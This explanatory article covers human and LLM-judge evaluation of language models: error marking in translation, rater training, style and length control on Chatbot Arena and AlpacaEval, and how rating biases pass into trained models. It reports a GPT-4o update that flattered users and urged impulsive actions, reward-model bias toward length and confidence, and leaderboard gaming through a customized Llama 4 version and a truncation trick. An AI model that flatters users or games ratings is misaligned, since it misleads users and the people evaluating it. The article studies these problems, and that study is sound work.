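A score of 3 out of 5 can reflect anything the rater noticed, and nobody can tell afterwards what it was. When a rater marks an error instead, she makes a specific claim that another person can check, for instance that this phrase gives the wrong dose. If she vaguely dislikes an answer, she has to find something wrong with it before she can lower its score.

The evaluator can also get separate scores for adequacy and fluency from a single reading. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) describes how researchers do this by sorting the marked MQM errors into two groups.

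Having raters mark errors helps much less with the errors they overlook, for instance because the text sounds confident or makes a good first impression. The marks show that the marked errors are real, but not that raters searched every text equally well.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested a cheaper version of MQM. Annotators highlight each error as major or minor, without naming its type, and then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their highlights in view. They typically took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM, and didn't need training in MQM's categories. The method ranked 95% of system pairs in the same order as an independent, high-quality MQM evaluation, matching it as well as a repeat of MQM did.

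The final score lets general impressions affect the rating again. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. Annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but marked the damage only 56% of the time. They evidently lowered some scores because of real errors that they hadn't marked, and the scores did rank systems better than the marks alone. But a rater can just as easily lower a score for clumsy style, so an evaluator measuring accuracy should base the result on the marked errors.

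The error marks are far from complete. The independent MQM evaluation contained about seven times as many errors per segment as Kocmi and colleagues' first round of annotation. When MQM annotators repeated their own work after two months, they marked overlapping text only about 30% of the time. In the paper's table, the new method had lower agreement than MQM on one measure, although Kocmi and colleagues state that it beat MQM on all of them. When annotators repeated their work, one of the two correlations was 0.149 for the new method and 0.207 for MQM.

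### Error marking in later translation campaigns

WMT has nevertheless moved in this direction. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) reports that WMT collected plain scores from mostly non-expert raters between 2015 and 2023, began collecting MQM data in 2020, and introduced error span annotation in 2024. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that error span annotation covered 14 language pairs and five domains by 2025.

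The choice of rating method matters more now that translation systems are better. In Freitag and colleagues' study, human translations ranked first by a wide margin. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that machine translations now beat the human reference on accuracy, and that different rating methods rank the systems differently. It also criticizes both MQM and error span annotation for focusing heavily on accuracy. Raters can mark a mistranslation more easily than a lack of elegance, so an evaluator who cares about style needs another measure for it.

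A newer variant combines marking errors with comparing translations. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators up to four Japanese translations of the same English document side by side. The translators marked errors and scored each version separately. With three versions instead of one, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average disagreement between annotators fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100.

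Zouhar and colleagues present this as a gain in quality as well as speed, but annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, and gave every system a higher score. Some of the time saved may have come from less thorough checking. The closer agreement doesn't rule this out, because the experiment had no list of known errors. The human translation also rose from fifth place to third, although the scores around it were close enough that chance could explain the change.

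Showing texts together also creates a hidden factor, the quality of the other texts. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored slightly lower when a stronger one was on the screen. Mixing the systems at random spreads this effect fairly evenly among them. Position on the screen made little difference.

### What training and instructions achieve

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested three kinds of brief training on a related task, guessing whether a person or GPT-3 had written a story, news article or recipe. Each condition had 390 online workers, who judged five texts each. One group read instructions that recommended looking at repetition and factual errors and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. A second group practised on three texts and a third on three pairs of texts, and both saw the right answers with explanations.

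| Training | Correct guesses | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $1.25 |
| Written instructions | 52% | $1.25 |
| Three practice texts | 55% | $1.75 |
| Three practice pairs | 53% | $2.25 |

Only the practice texts produced a significant improvement, and this improvement was not significant for stories, articles or recipes taken separately. The two-point gain from instructions has a margin of error of about three points, so the warning about style may have done nothing or helped a little.

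Practice changed what people paid attention to. Clark and colleagues classified 150 of the workers' explanations from each of two groups. Without training, 47% of the points workers raised concerned form and 25% concerned content. After the practice texts, 33% concerned form and 50% concerned content. Evaluators of accuracy want raters to attend to content, but here doing so improved their guesses only a little, perhaps because the texts contained few clues to their author. Raters who look for factual errors, by contrast, can find them in the text.

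The evidence from translation is a little more encouraging. In a smaller experiment, Zouhar and colleagues compared ordinary error span annotation with a version that added clearer guidelines, an interactive tutorial and a scale that described each range of scores. Disagreement between annotators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, and they marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8. They also took 11% longer. The experiment tested the three changes together, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

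None of these experiments tested the obvious instruction, "ignore the length of the answer", so an evaluator shouldn't assume that it works until she has tested it. Clark and colleagues' warning about style comes close, but their workers were identifying authors, not rating quality. The evaluator can use the padded answers described earlier, give the instruction to half the raters, and compare the effect of padding in the two groups. She should include answers that are longer because they are more complete, since raters who try too hard to ignore length may mark these down. Detecting a change as large as the length effect takes about four times as many ratings as detecting the effect itself, because she is comparing two differences.

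### A protocol for rating the accuracy of 200 answers

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of two chatbots, A or B, gives more accurate answers about medicines. Both have answered the same 100 patient questions. The following plan is meant to limit how much tone, length, layout and reputation affect the result.

1. **Write the criterion.** An answer is inaccurate if it contains at least one claim that the hospital's drug reference contradicts, or states as certain something that the reference calls uncertain. Missing information belongs to completeness, which another panel can rate.
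2. **Prepare the answers.** Remove the chatbots' names and any phrase that gives them away. Show every answer in the same font, without bold text or headings, but keep lists, because turning them into prose could change a condition.
3. **Plant known errors.** Take 20 further answers from each chatbot that two pharmacists have checked and found correct. Change one fact in each, leaving the tone and length alone, and mix these 40 answers with the others.
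4. **Choose and assign raters.** Hire four other pharmacists. Two of them check each of the 200 answers independently, and the same two check both answers to a question, so that a strict rater affects A and B equally. They see the two answers in different sessions, with the order of A and B randomized, because checking the first makes errors in the second easier to find. All four check the planted errors. Each pharmacist reads 140 answers, which takes 14 hours at six minutes each.
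5. **Train them.** Give each rater six practice answers from a third chatbot, with feedback. Include a polished answer that is wrong and a clumsy one that is right.
6. **Ask one question.** "Which statements in this answer, if any, does the reference contradict or describe as less certain?" Raters highlight each statement and paste in the relevant passage. They also paste in a passage for the three claims that matter most to the patient, even if these are correct, so that they can't accept a confident answer without looking anything up. The form has no overall score.
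7. **Check the marks.** A fifth pharmacist, who doesn't know which chatbot wrote the answer, compares each marked statement with the reference. An error counts if at least one rater found it and the fifth pharmacist confirms it. This keeps errors that one rater missed without counting false alarms.
8. **Correct for missed errors.** For each chatbot, calculate how often a pair of raters found the planted error, averaging over the six possible pairs. Then divide the reported error rate by that figure.

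Suppose the raters find errors in 15 of A's answers and 16 of B's, so A looks slightly better. If pairs of raters found 75% of the errors planted in A's answers and 90% of those in B's, the corrected rates are 20% for A and about 18% for B. The order reverses, but the hospital should not choose B on this evidence. With 100 answers per chatbot, the study can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more in the reported rates. Twenty planted errors per chatbot give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, and the correction assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones.

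*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a five-part form for writing up the study. The hospital can complete most of it before the study starts and submit it as a preregistration, a public record of the plan. The entries below also include details that Howcroft and colleagues or Schoch and colleagues recommend reporting.

| Part of the datasheet | What the hospital would report |
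|---|---|
| Paper and resources | Links to the answers, the planted errors, the instructions and every mark |
| Systems | Names and versions of A and B, the date of the answers and their language |
| Sample, raters and design | How it drew the 100 questions; the 14-point detectable difference; the raters' profession, recruitment, pay and training; any ties to the hospital's project team; answers per rater and their order |
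| Criterion | Its name and full definition, the exact question and the rule for counting an error |
| Ethics | Any ethics approval and how the hospital protected the patients who asked the questions |

The hospital should add each chatbot's average answer length and the share of planted errors that raters found in its answers. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a chatbot made fewer errors or raters missed more of them.

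## Adjusting scores for style after the ratings are in

Once the votes are in, an analyst can't redesign the rating task. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, for example, have already compared answers that differ in length and layout. The analyst can only estimate how each model would have done if the answers had been alike in length and layout, usually by adding style terms to the Bradley–Terry model.

### From a win rate to a score

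Give every model a positive strength $s$, and suppose that A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

If A has a strength of 3 and B of 2, A wins 60% of the time. The odds of A winning, $P/(1-P)$, are then $s_A/s_B$, or 3 to 2. Taking logarithms and writing $\beta$ for $\ln s$ gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = \beta_A - \beta_B$$

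A logistic regression with one column per model can estimate the scores. A model's column contains 1 if that model wrote the left-hand answer, −1 if it wrote the right-hand one and 0 if it wasn't in the comparison. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so leaderboards fix the average at a round number such as 1,000. Many also multiply the scores by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to get Elo points, where a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one.

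The model lets a leaderboard rank competitors that have never been compared directly. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, A should beat C with odds of 3 to 1. Real votes don't follow this rule exactly. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, but a developer who uses only the scores to compare a new version with the old one will tend to underestimate the difference.

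### Adding style terms

Style enters the equation as one more term:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z$$

Here $z$ is the difference in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ is the weight that voters appear to give it. If there are several features, each has its own $z$ and $\gamma$, and the analyst adds the products. The regression estimates the weights and the model scores together. The scores then describe how often A would beat B if both answers had the same length and formatting ($z = 0$).

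LMSYS, the research group that launched Chatbot Arena, introduced this correction in August 2024 under the name "style control". LMSYS's *Does style matter?* lists four features: the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, bold passages and list items. The difference in length is

$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

and the other features follow the same pattern. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500 ($z$ = 0.02), but an answer of 40 is much longer than one of 20 ($z$ = 0.33), although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

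Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.405, or about 70 Elo points. A's answers have 600 tokens and B's have 300, so $z$ = 300/900 = 1/3. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, length accounts for 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 of the 0.405. The remaining 0.105 corresponds to a win rate of 52.6%, or about 18 Elo points.

These numbers are invented, and 0.9 is not comparable with LMSYS's published coefficients because LMSYS also standardizes each $z$. Its coefficients therefore give the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in $z$. If $z$ had a standard deviation of 0.3, a $\gamma$ of 0.9 would be 0.27 on LMSYS's scale.

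### Why the lengths have to vary

The 60% win rate alone can't tell the analyst that $\gamma$ is 0.9. If A's answers are always twice as long as B's, $z$ is 1/3 in every comparison, and the votes determine only the sum

$$(\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma/3 = 0.405$$

A lead of 0.405 with no effect of length fits the votes perfectly, but so does no lead with a $\gamma$ of 1.22. A million more votes of the same kind would not help distinguish between these two explanations.

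Now suppose that A and B sometimes write answers of equal length, and that A wins 52.6% of those comparisons. The log-odds are 0.105 when $z$ is zero and 0.405 when it is 1/3, so $\gamma$ is 0.30 divided by 1/3, or 0.9. Adding more models is a poor substitute for this variation in length, because if each model always writes answers of one length, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of the model.

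In practice, the estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a model does better than usual when its answer is longer than usual. This is safer than comparing wordy models with terse ones, which may differ in many other ways. *What Wins a Vote?*, the study of the French site Compar:IA, found that an extra standard deviation of bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning when the regression ignored which model wrote each answer, and 11.0% higher odds when it included a term for each model. But some confounding can remain, because a model may write more about subjects it knows well. Its longer answers would then win more often even if voters didn't care about length, and $\gamma$ would be too high.

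### What style control changed on Chatbot Arena

Length was by far the strongest of the four features in 2024. Its coefficient was 0.249, which means an answer one standard deviation longer would have a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

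The top of the ranking hardly changed, but some lower-ranked models moved many places. The table shows ranks before and after controlling for all four features, both for all questions and for a category of hard ones.

| Model | All questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

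Presentation had apparently raised the two small models' scores a good deal. LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational. In its example, explaining the reasoning behind an answer may make the answer both longer and better.

Length doesn't dominate everywhere. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then asked visitors to a conference and a website to compare the results. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. It won 57% when it was at most 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The researchers used Arena's four features but estimated the coefficients from their own votes.

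| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Lists mattered much more to these voters than to Arena's in 2024. The coefficient for lists had a 95% interval of 0.118 to 0.485 in the first round. The changes between the two rounds are less certain. The coefficient for length more than doubled, but its first-round interval was −0.036 to 0.370, so chance could explain the increase. An evaluator should estimate the coefficients from her own votes rather than use Arena's, and she needs enough votes to do so. In the worked example, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 would leave A about 41 points ahead, while a $\gamma$ of 1.3 would put it 5 points behind.

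### Sentiment control

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended style control to emoji and emotional tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbots' side of each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. It was told to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject. The table gives the coefficients with and without Arena's original four features in the regression.

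| Feature | With length and formatting | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Number of emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Voters favoured a cheerful tone, and emoji had almost no effect once the regression included tone. These coefficients are all small compared with the one for length, 0.238 in the same regression. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

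Simple win rates make tone look more important. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures aren't adjusted for model, length or formatting, so a model whose answers are both more positive and better would produce the same result. What users ask for also affects which tone wins. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because some users asked the chatbot to insult them.

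### How Arena applies corrections now

Style control has been the default view on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control. Its public collection of leaderboards has no separate version for sentiment control, although Chen and colleagues had planned to extend sentiment control to every category. Anyone can rerun the calculation on their own votes with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the rankings.

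The default varies by task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena returned its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

In May 2026, Arena added two corrections unrelated to style. It had begun to interrupt some one-to-one chats and ask the user to compare two models' next answers. Users tended to vote for the answer on the left, and for models made by the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena gave each effect its own term in the regression. Position is the easiest kind of factor to correct for, because nobody thinks it is part of an answer's quality. The company term is more debatable, since a model that continues in a familiar style may suit the user better.

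On Arena's site, "raw rank" means a model's place in the list when there are no ties, not its rank without style control.

### Length control for LLM judges

The related method for LLM judges is older than Arena's style control. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both sets of answers had the same length. They fitted

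$$\log\frac{P(m \text{ wins})}{P(b \text{ wins})} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{length}}}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x$$

where $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the length differences and $d_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The function tanh levels off, so each extra word counts for less as the gap in length grows. After fitting the equation, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted win rates over the instructions. Unlike Arena, they estimate a separate length effect, $\phi_m$, for each model.

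The correction made the score much harder to inflate. Before length control, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. After length control, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with a p-value of 0.07. Arena had no style control at the time, so the closer match doesn't show that the new ranking measured quality apart from style. The match may have improved because the LLM judge had favored longer answers more than people did.

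A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that compared well with the baseline and were about the same length. The altered set had a win rate of 3.7%, but length control raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. A penalty on large length effects lowered the rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

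Other benchmarks have since adopted length control. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses the version built into Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with an LLM judge, and reports both standard and length-controlled scores. Its own model's score on hard questions fell from 20.40 to 17.30 after the correction.

### When the correction removes real quality

All these methods subtract the whole association between length and winning, including any part due to better content. In the worked example, suppose that only a third of $\gamma$, or 0.3, reflects raters' preference for length itself, and the other 0.6 reflects useful content that takes extra words, such as safety warnings. Length is then partly a mediator, and the right correction is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.10 instead of 0.30.

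| Correction | A's lead (log-odds) | A's win rate | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 60.0% | 70 |
| Liking for length only | 0.305 | 57.6% | 53 |
| Whole association | 0.105 | 52.6% | 18 |

The raw score overstates A's lead by 17 points, but the adjusted score understates it by 35, so style control has roughly doubled the error. With a different split, it would have reduced the error, and we can't tell from the votes which split is right.

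An experiment with padded answers can measure how much people like length itself. If people choose an answer padded to twice its length, with no added content, 52.5% of the time, the liking for length is worth 0.10 in log-odds, and the analyst can subtract that amount instead. The effect may even be negative. In the edited pairs described earlier, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time, so a correction based on that result would raise the scores of wordy models.

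Controlling for loading time is a clearer case of over-correction. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and the time each answer took to load. Users tended to prefer slower answers. Scale AI suggests that people associate a wait with more careful thought, but some of the slower models were doing more reasoning, and their answers to difficult questions were better. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. Part of that drop was probably a penalty for reasoning that improved the model's answers. With all three controls together, it fell only to third.

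If style control mostly removed bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with tests that don't depend on anyone's taste. *What Wins a Vote?* found that controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven capability benchmarks it checked, for example from 0.717 to 0.703 for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. None of the changes was clearly different from zero, so the result doesn't show that the correction did harm, but it also doesn't support the idea that adjusted scores reflect capability better.

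The best argument for the correction is that raw scores give developers a reason to pad their answers. Making an answer longer is much easier than making it better, and the experiment with GPT-4 Turbo shows how much an uncorrected LLM judge can reward added length. Where developers compete for rank, a correction that removes credit for some real quality may still do less damage than no correction.

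### Properties that nobody measured

An adjusted score still includes the effects of everything that isn't in the regression. Arena's four features don't cover confidence, flattery or choice of words. *What Wins a Vote?* added measures of language to the usual ones and found that varied vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning than bold text was. An answer with one standard deviation more variety had 16.8% higher odds of winning. A leaderboard that controls only for length and formatting counts the effect of vocabulary as part of the model's strength.

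Each added feature may remove some real quality from the scores, so adding more isn't a complete answer. Varied vocabulary, for example, may be a matter of style or may come from the technical terms that a precise answer needs. Features also overlap, so adding one changes the estimates for the others. The effect of bold text fell from 20.4% to 11.0% after the study added length and language. The choice of features can therefore matter as much as the votes. With the full set, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

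Higher-rated models on Compar:IA also tend to use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60 between a model's average amount of formatting and its uncorrected rating. This is probably both because voters reward formatting and because good models format their answers well.

### One coefficient for every question

A single $\gamma$ assumes that a given difference in style has the same effect on every vote. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 1.8 for how-to questions and zero for translations, with equal numbers of each. Using the average of 0.9 will subtract too little from the score of a model that is wordy only in its how-to answers, and too much from the score of one that is wordy only in its translations.

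The votes on Compar:IA suggest that the effects of style vary with the task and the length of the conversation. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning when the user asked for code, but 6.1% lower odds when the user asked for a piece of writing. Across all questions, the association was close to zero. Bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds in conversations with a single question and only 7.4% higher odds in longer ones, although the people who continued a conversation may have differed in other ways. The results by task are exploratory, because simple keyword rules sorted the questions and left about a third of them unclassified.

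Length had a larger effect among short answers (44.6% per standard deviation) than among long ones (6.3%). Arena's formula already accounts for some of this difference, because an extra 100 tokens changes $z$ more when the answers are short. To account for the rest, an analyst can estimate $\gamma$ separately for each type of question if each type has enough votes. If the estimates are too noisy to use, she should at least report scores by type, so readers can see whether a model's rank depends on one kind of question.

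### When users want the style

If users count formatting as part of quality, an adjusted score can mislead anyone trying to predict their choices. In the second round of RSI Arena, NVIDIA's own chatbot led the one trained by GPT-6 Astra by 93 points before style control and trailed it by 7 points after. When visitors compared the two directly in a short extra round, they chose NVIDIA's chatbot 39 times and the other 18 times, so the raw scores would have been the better guide for a company that wanted to know which one its customers would prefer.

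Unlike the raw scores, the adjusted scores estimate which model would win if both wrote in the same style. This is useful to a developer who will set the length and layout herself, but it is only a prediction. She can test it by giving both models the same style instructions and collecting new votes.

### When to publish both scores

*What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This is the right default whenever a factor, such as length or formatting, might be part of quality. The two rankings can differ greatly. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. A reader who saw only one of these rankings could not tell how much the correction changes the order.

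One score is enough in two situations. If the factor can't be part of quality, such as position on the screen, the operator can publish only the corrected score and describe the correction. If length hardly varies within models, or there are too few votes to estimate $\gamma$, she should publish only the raw score and report each model's average length beside it.

When the operator publishes both rankings, she should also list the features, their coefficients and the intervals around them. The interval for each adjusted score has to include the uncertainty in $\gamma$. She can compute such intervals by resampling the votes and refitting the whole regression each time. Readers should compare the gaps between models rather than one model's two scores, because the average score is fixed separately in each ranking. If model A leads model B in both rankings, that conclusion doesn't depend on the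 style correction. If their order changes, the operator can't tell from the votes which model is better, and she needs an experiment that changes the style and keeps the content.

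## What hidden factors do to models trained or tested on ratings

Developers use human ratings to train language models as well as to rank them. Training can make a model's writing reflect a hidden factor in the ratings, and the change may look like progress in a later evaluation with similar raters.

### From votes to a writing habit

Confident tone can serve as an example of how this happens.

1. Raters choose the more confident of two answers more often, even when both are equally accurate.
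2. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices. It learns to score confident answers higher, because confidence helps to predict the votes.
3. The developer trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, and its answers become more confident.
4. New raters with the same preference compare the new model with the old one and choose the new one. The developer records an improvement, although accuracy has not changed.

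The third step can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Developers usually penalize the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Under such a penalty, training that reaches its optimum gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the original model's probability of writing $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If confidence adds $b$ to the reward, the odds of a confident answer grow by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. Suppose raters choose the confident answer in 55% of otherwise equal pairs, which makes $b$ about 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds then grow by a factor of 7.4, and a model that was confident half the time becomes confident 88% of the time. Actual training may stop before it gets that far.

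Experiments support the first two steps. Hosking and colleagues found that people overlook more errors in assertive answers, and Movva and colleagues changed which answers a reward model scored higher by reversing some of the votes it was trained on. For many other features, including length, most of the evidence that raters favour them comes from uncontrolled votes.

### Planting a bias in the votes

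With real votes, nobody knows how much of a preference is bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, therefore simulated raters whose biases they had chosen. They took existing pairs of chatbot answers and ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. Four of the sixty simulated raters voted on each pair. On average, each bias added about 1.0 to the log-odds of choosing the answer with the favoured name, enough to make a rater choose it in 73% of otherwise equal pairs.

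The researchers trained two models on these votes with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which combines the second and third steps by training the language model without a separate reward model. They also trained the same models with their own correction, BA-DPO. The table shows how likely each model was to sign with a favoured name.

| Model | Favoured names | Before training | DPO | BA-DPO |
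|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Women's | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Associated with Black people | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Women's | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Associated with Black people | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |

The models trained with DPO learned the bias and amplified it, using the favoured names far more often than 73% of the time. This is strong evidence for the third step, since the planted bias was the only reason the models used these names more often.

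BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift. It gives rater $k$ a bias $\theta_k$ and models each vote as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A chosen})}{P(\text{B chosen})} = r_A - r_B + \theta_k(g_A - g_B)$$

where $g$ is 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for one without it. When bias can explain a vote, the vote changes the model less. The test was favourable to the method, because the simulated raters voted according to this same equation. Real raters' liking for a feature may vary with the question. The developer also has to name the feature in advance, and when Ferrara and colleagues named only one of the two biases, the other stayed in the model.

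The developer can estimate from the votes how raters' biases differ, but has to choose the level they share, because the equation predicts exactly the same votes if every $\theta_k$ falls by 1 and the reward for the feature rises by 1. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was in the original model, but the developer can set a different target.

Ferrara and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, the dataset of expert and non-expert votes. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer and the larger model's 68 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. Nobody knows the right length for these answers, so removing half may be too much or too little. Raters had favoured markdown about as strongly as length, but DPO barely changed how often the models used it. The smaller model's rate went from 58% to 62%, a change within the margin of error.

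### Votes for the shorter, plainer answer

Another way to test the third step is to change only the reward model. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited a reward model so that its scores depended less on features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They then trained two small language models with each version. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 with the edited one. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 301, 318 and 291. The edit covered several features at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding length, but it shows that the reward model caused much of the growth. Another language model rated the answers about as good or better after training with the edited version.

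Liu and colleagues also collected 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes that went against the usual preference for style. In each pair, the voter chose an answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. The collection contains only such votes, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Five reward models agreed with the voters on an average of only 32.8% of these pairs, with individual models ranging from 20% to 51%. Some of this disagreement comes from how the researchers chose the pairs rather than from bias. If two out of three voters would prefer the longer answer to a question, the third voter's choice can still enter the collection, and a reward model that correctly predicts the majority will disagree with it. The edited reward models agreed with 50.8% of the votes on average.

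### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

Ferrara et al. and Liu et al. both used other models, rather than people, to judge the quality of the models they had trained. Much of the evidence for the last step, in which new raters reward the habit, comes from public cases rather than experiments.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in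 GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so this one may have partly measured what the training had rewarded. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and relied on the users' response. It has since promised to add such a test and to let testers' doubts block a release even when user trials look good.

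Users' ratings can therefore favour a version that its developer withdraws within days. It is less certain that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Its statement doesn't report an experiment that removed the thumbs signal alone. We also don't know whether users liked the flattery or something else in the update. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs, people chose the sycophantic version only about half the time.

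### The Llama 4 version on Arena

On 5 April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for Maverick. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributes the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta offered for download. Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the downloadable version to Arena and changed their rules.

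The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the published comparisons show consistently longer and more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The experimental version of Maverick also dropped in the ranking when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that placed the downloadable version around 32nd.

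A developer can adapt a version of a model to voters' preferences and have it rank much higher than the version most people can use. Style's share of that gap is unknown, because neither statement explains how Meta customized the model and the experimental version may also have given more useful answers.

Selection may have raised the advertised score too. *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models*, a news digest, reports a study's claim that Arena let Meta test 27 versions privately and publish only the best result. Arena disputed the study. If 27 equally good versions were each scored with a standard error of 10 points, chance alone would make the best score about 20 points too high on average.

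### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

A developer who knows that a reward model favours long answers can subtract points for length during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else this changes. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward of

$$\text{reward model's score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

and set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8, with four training runs for each value. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

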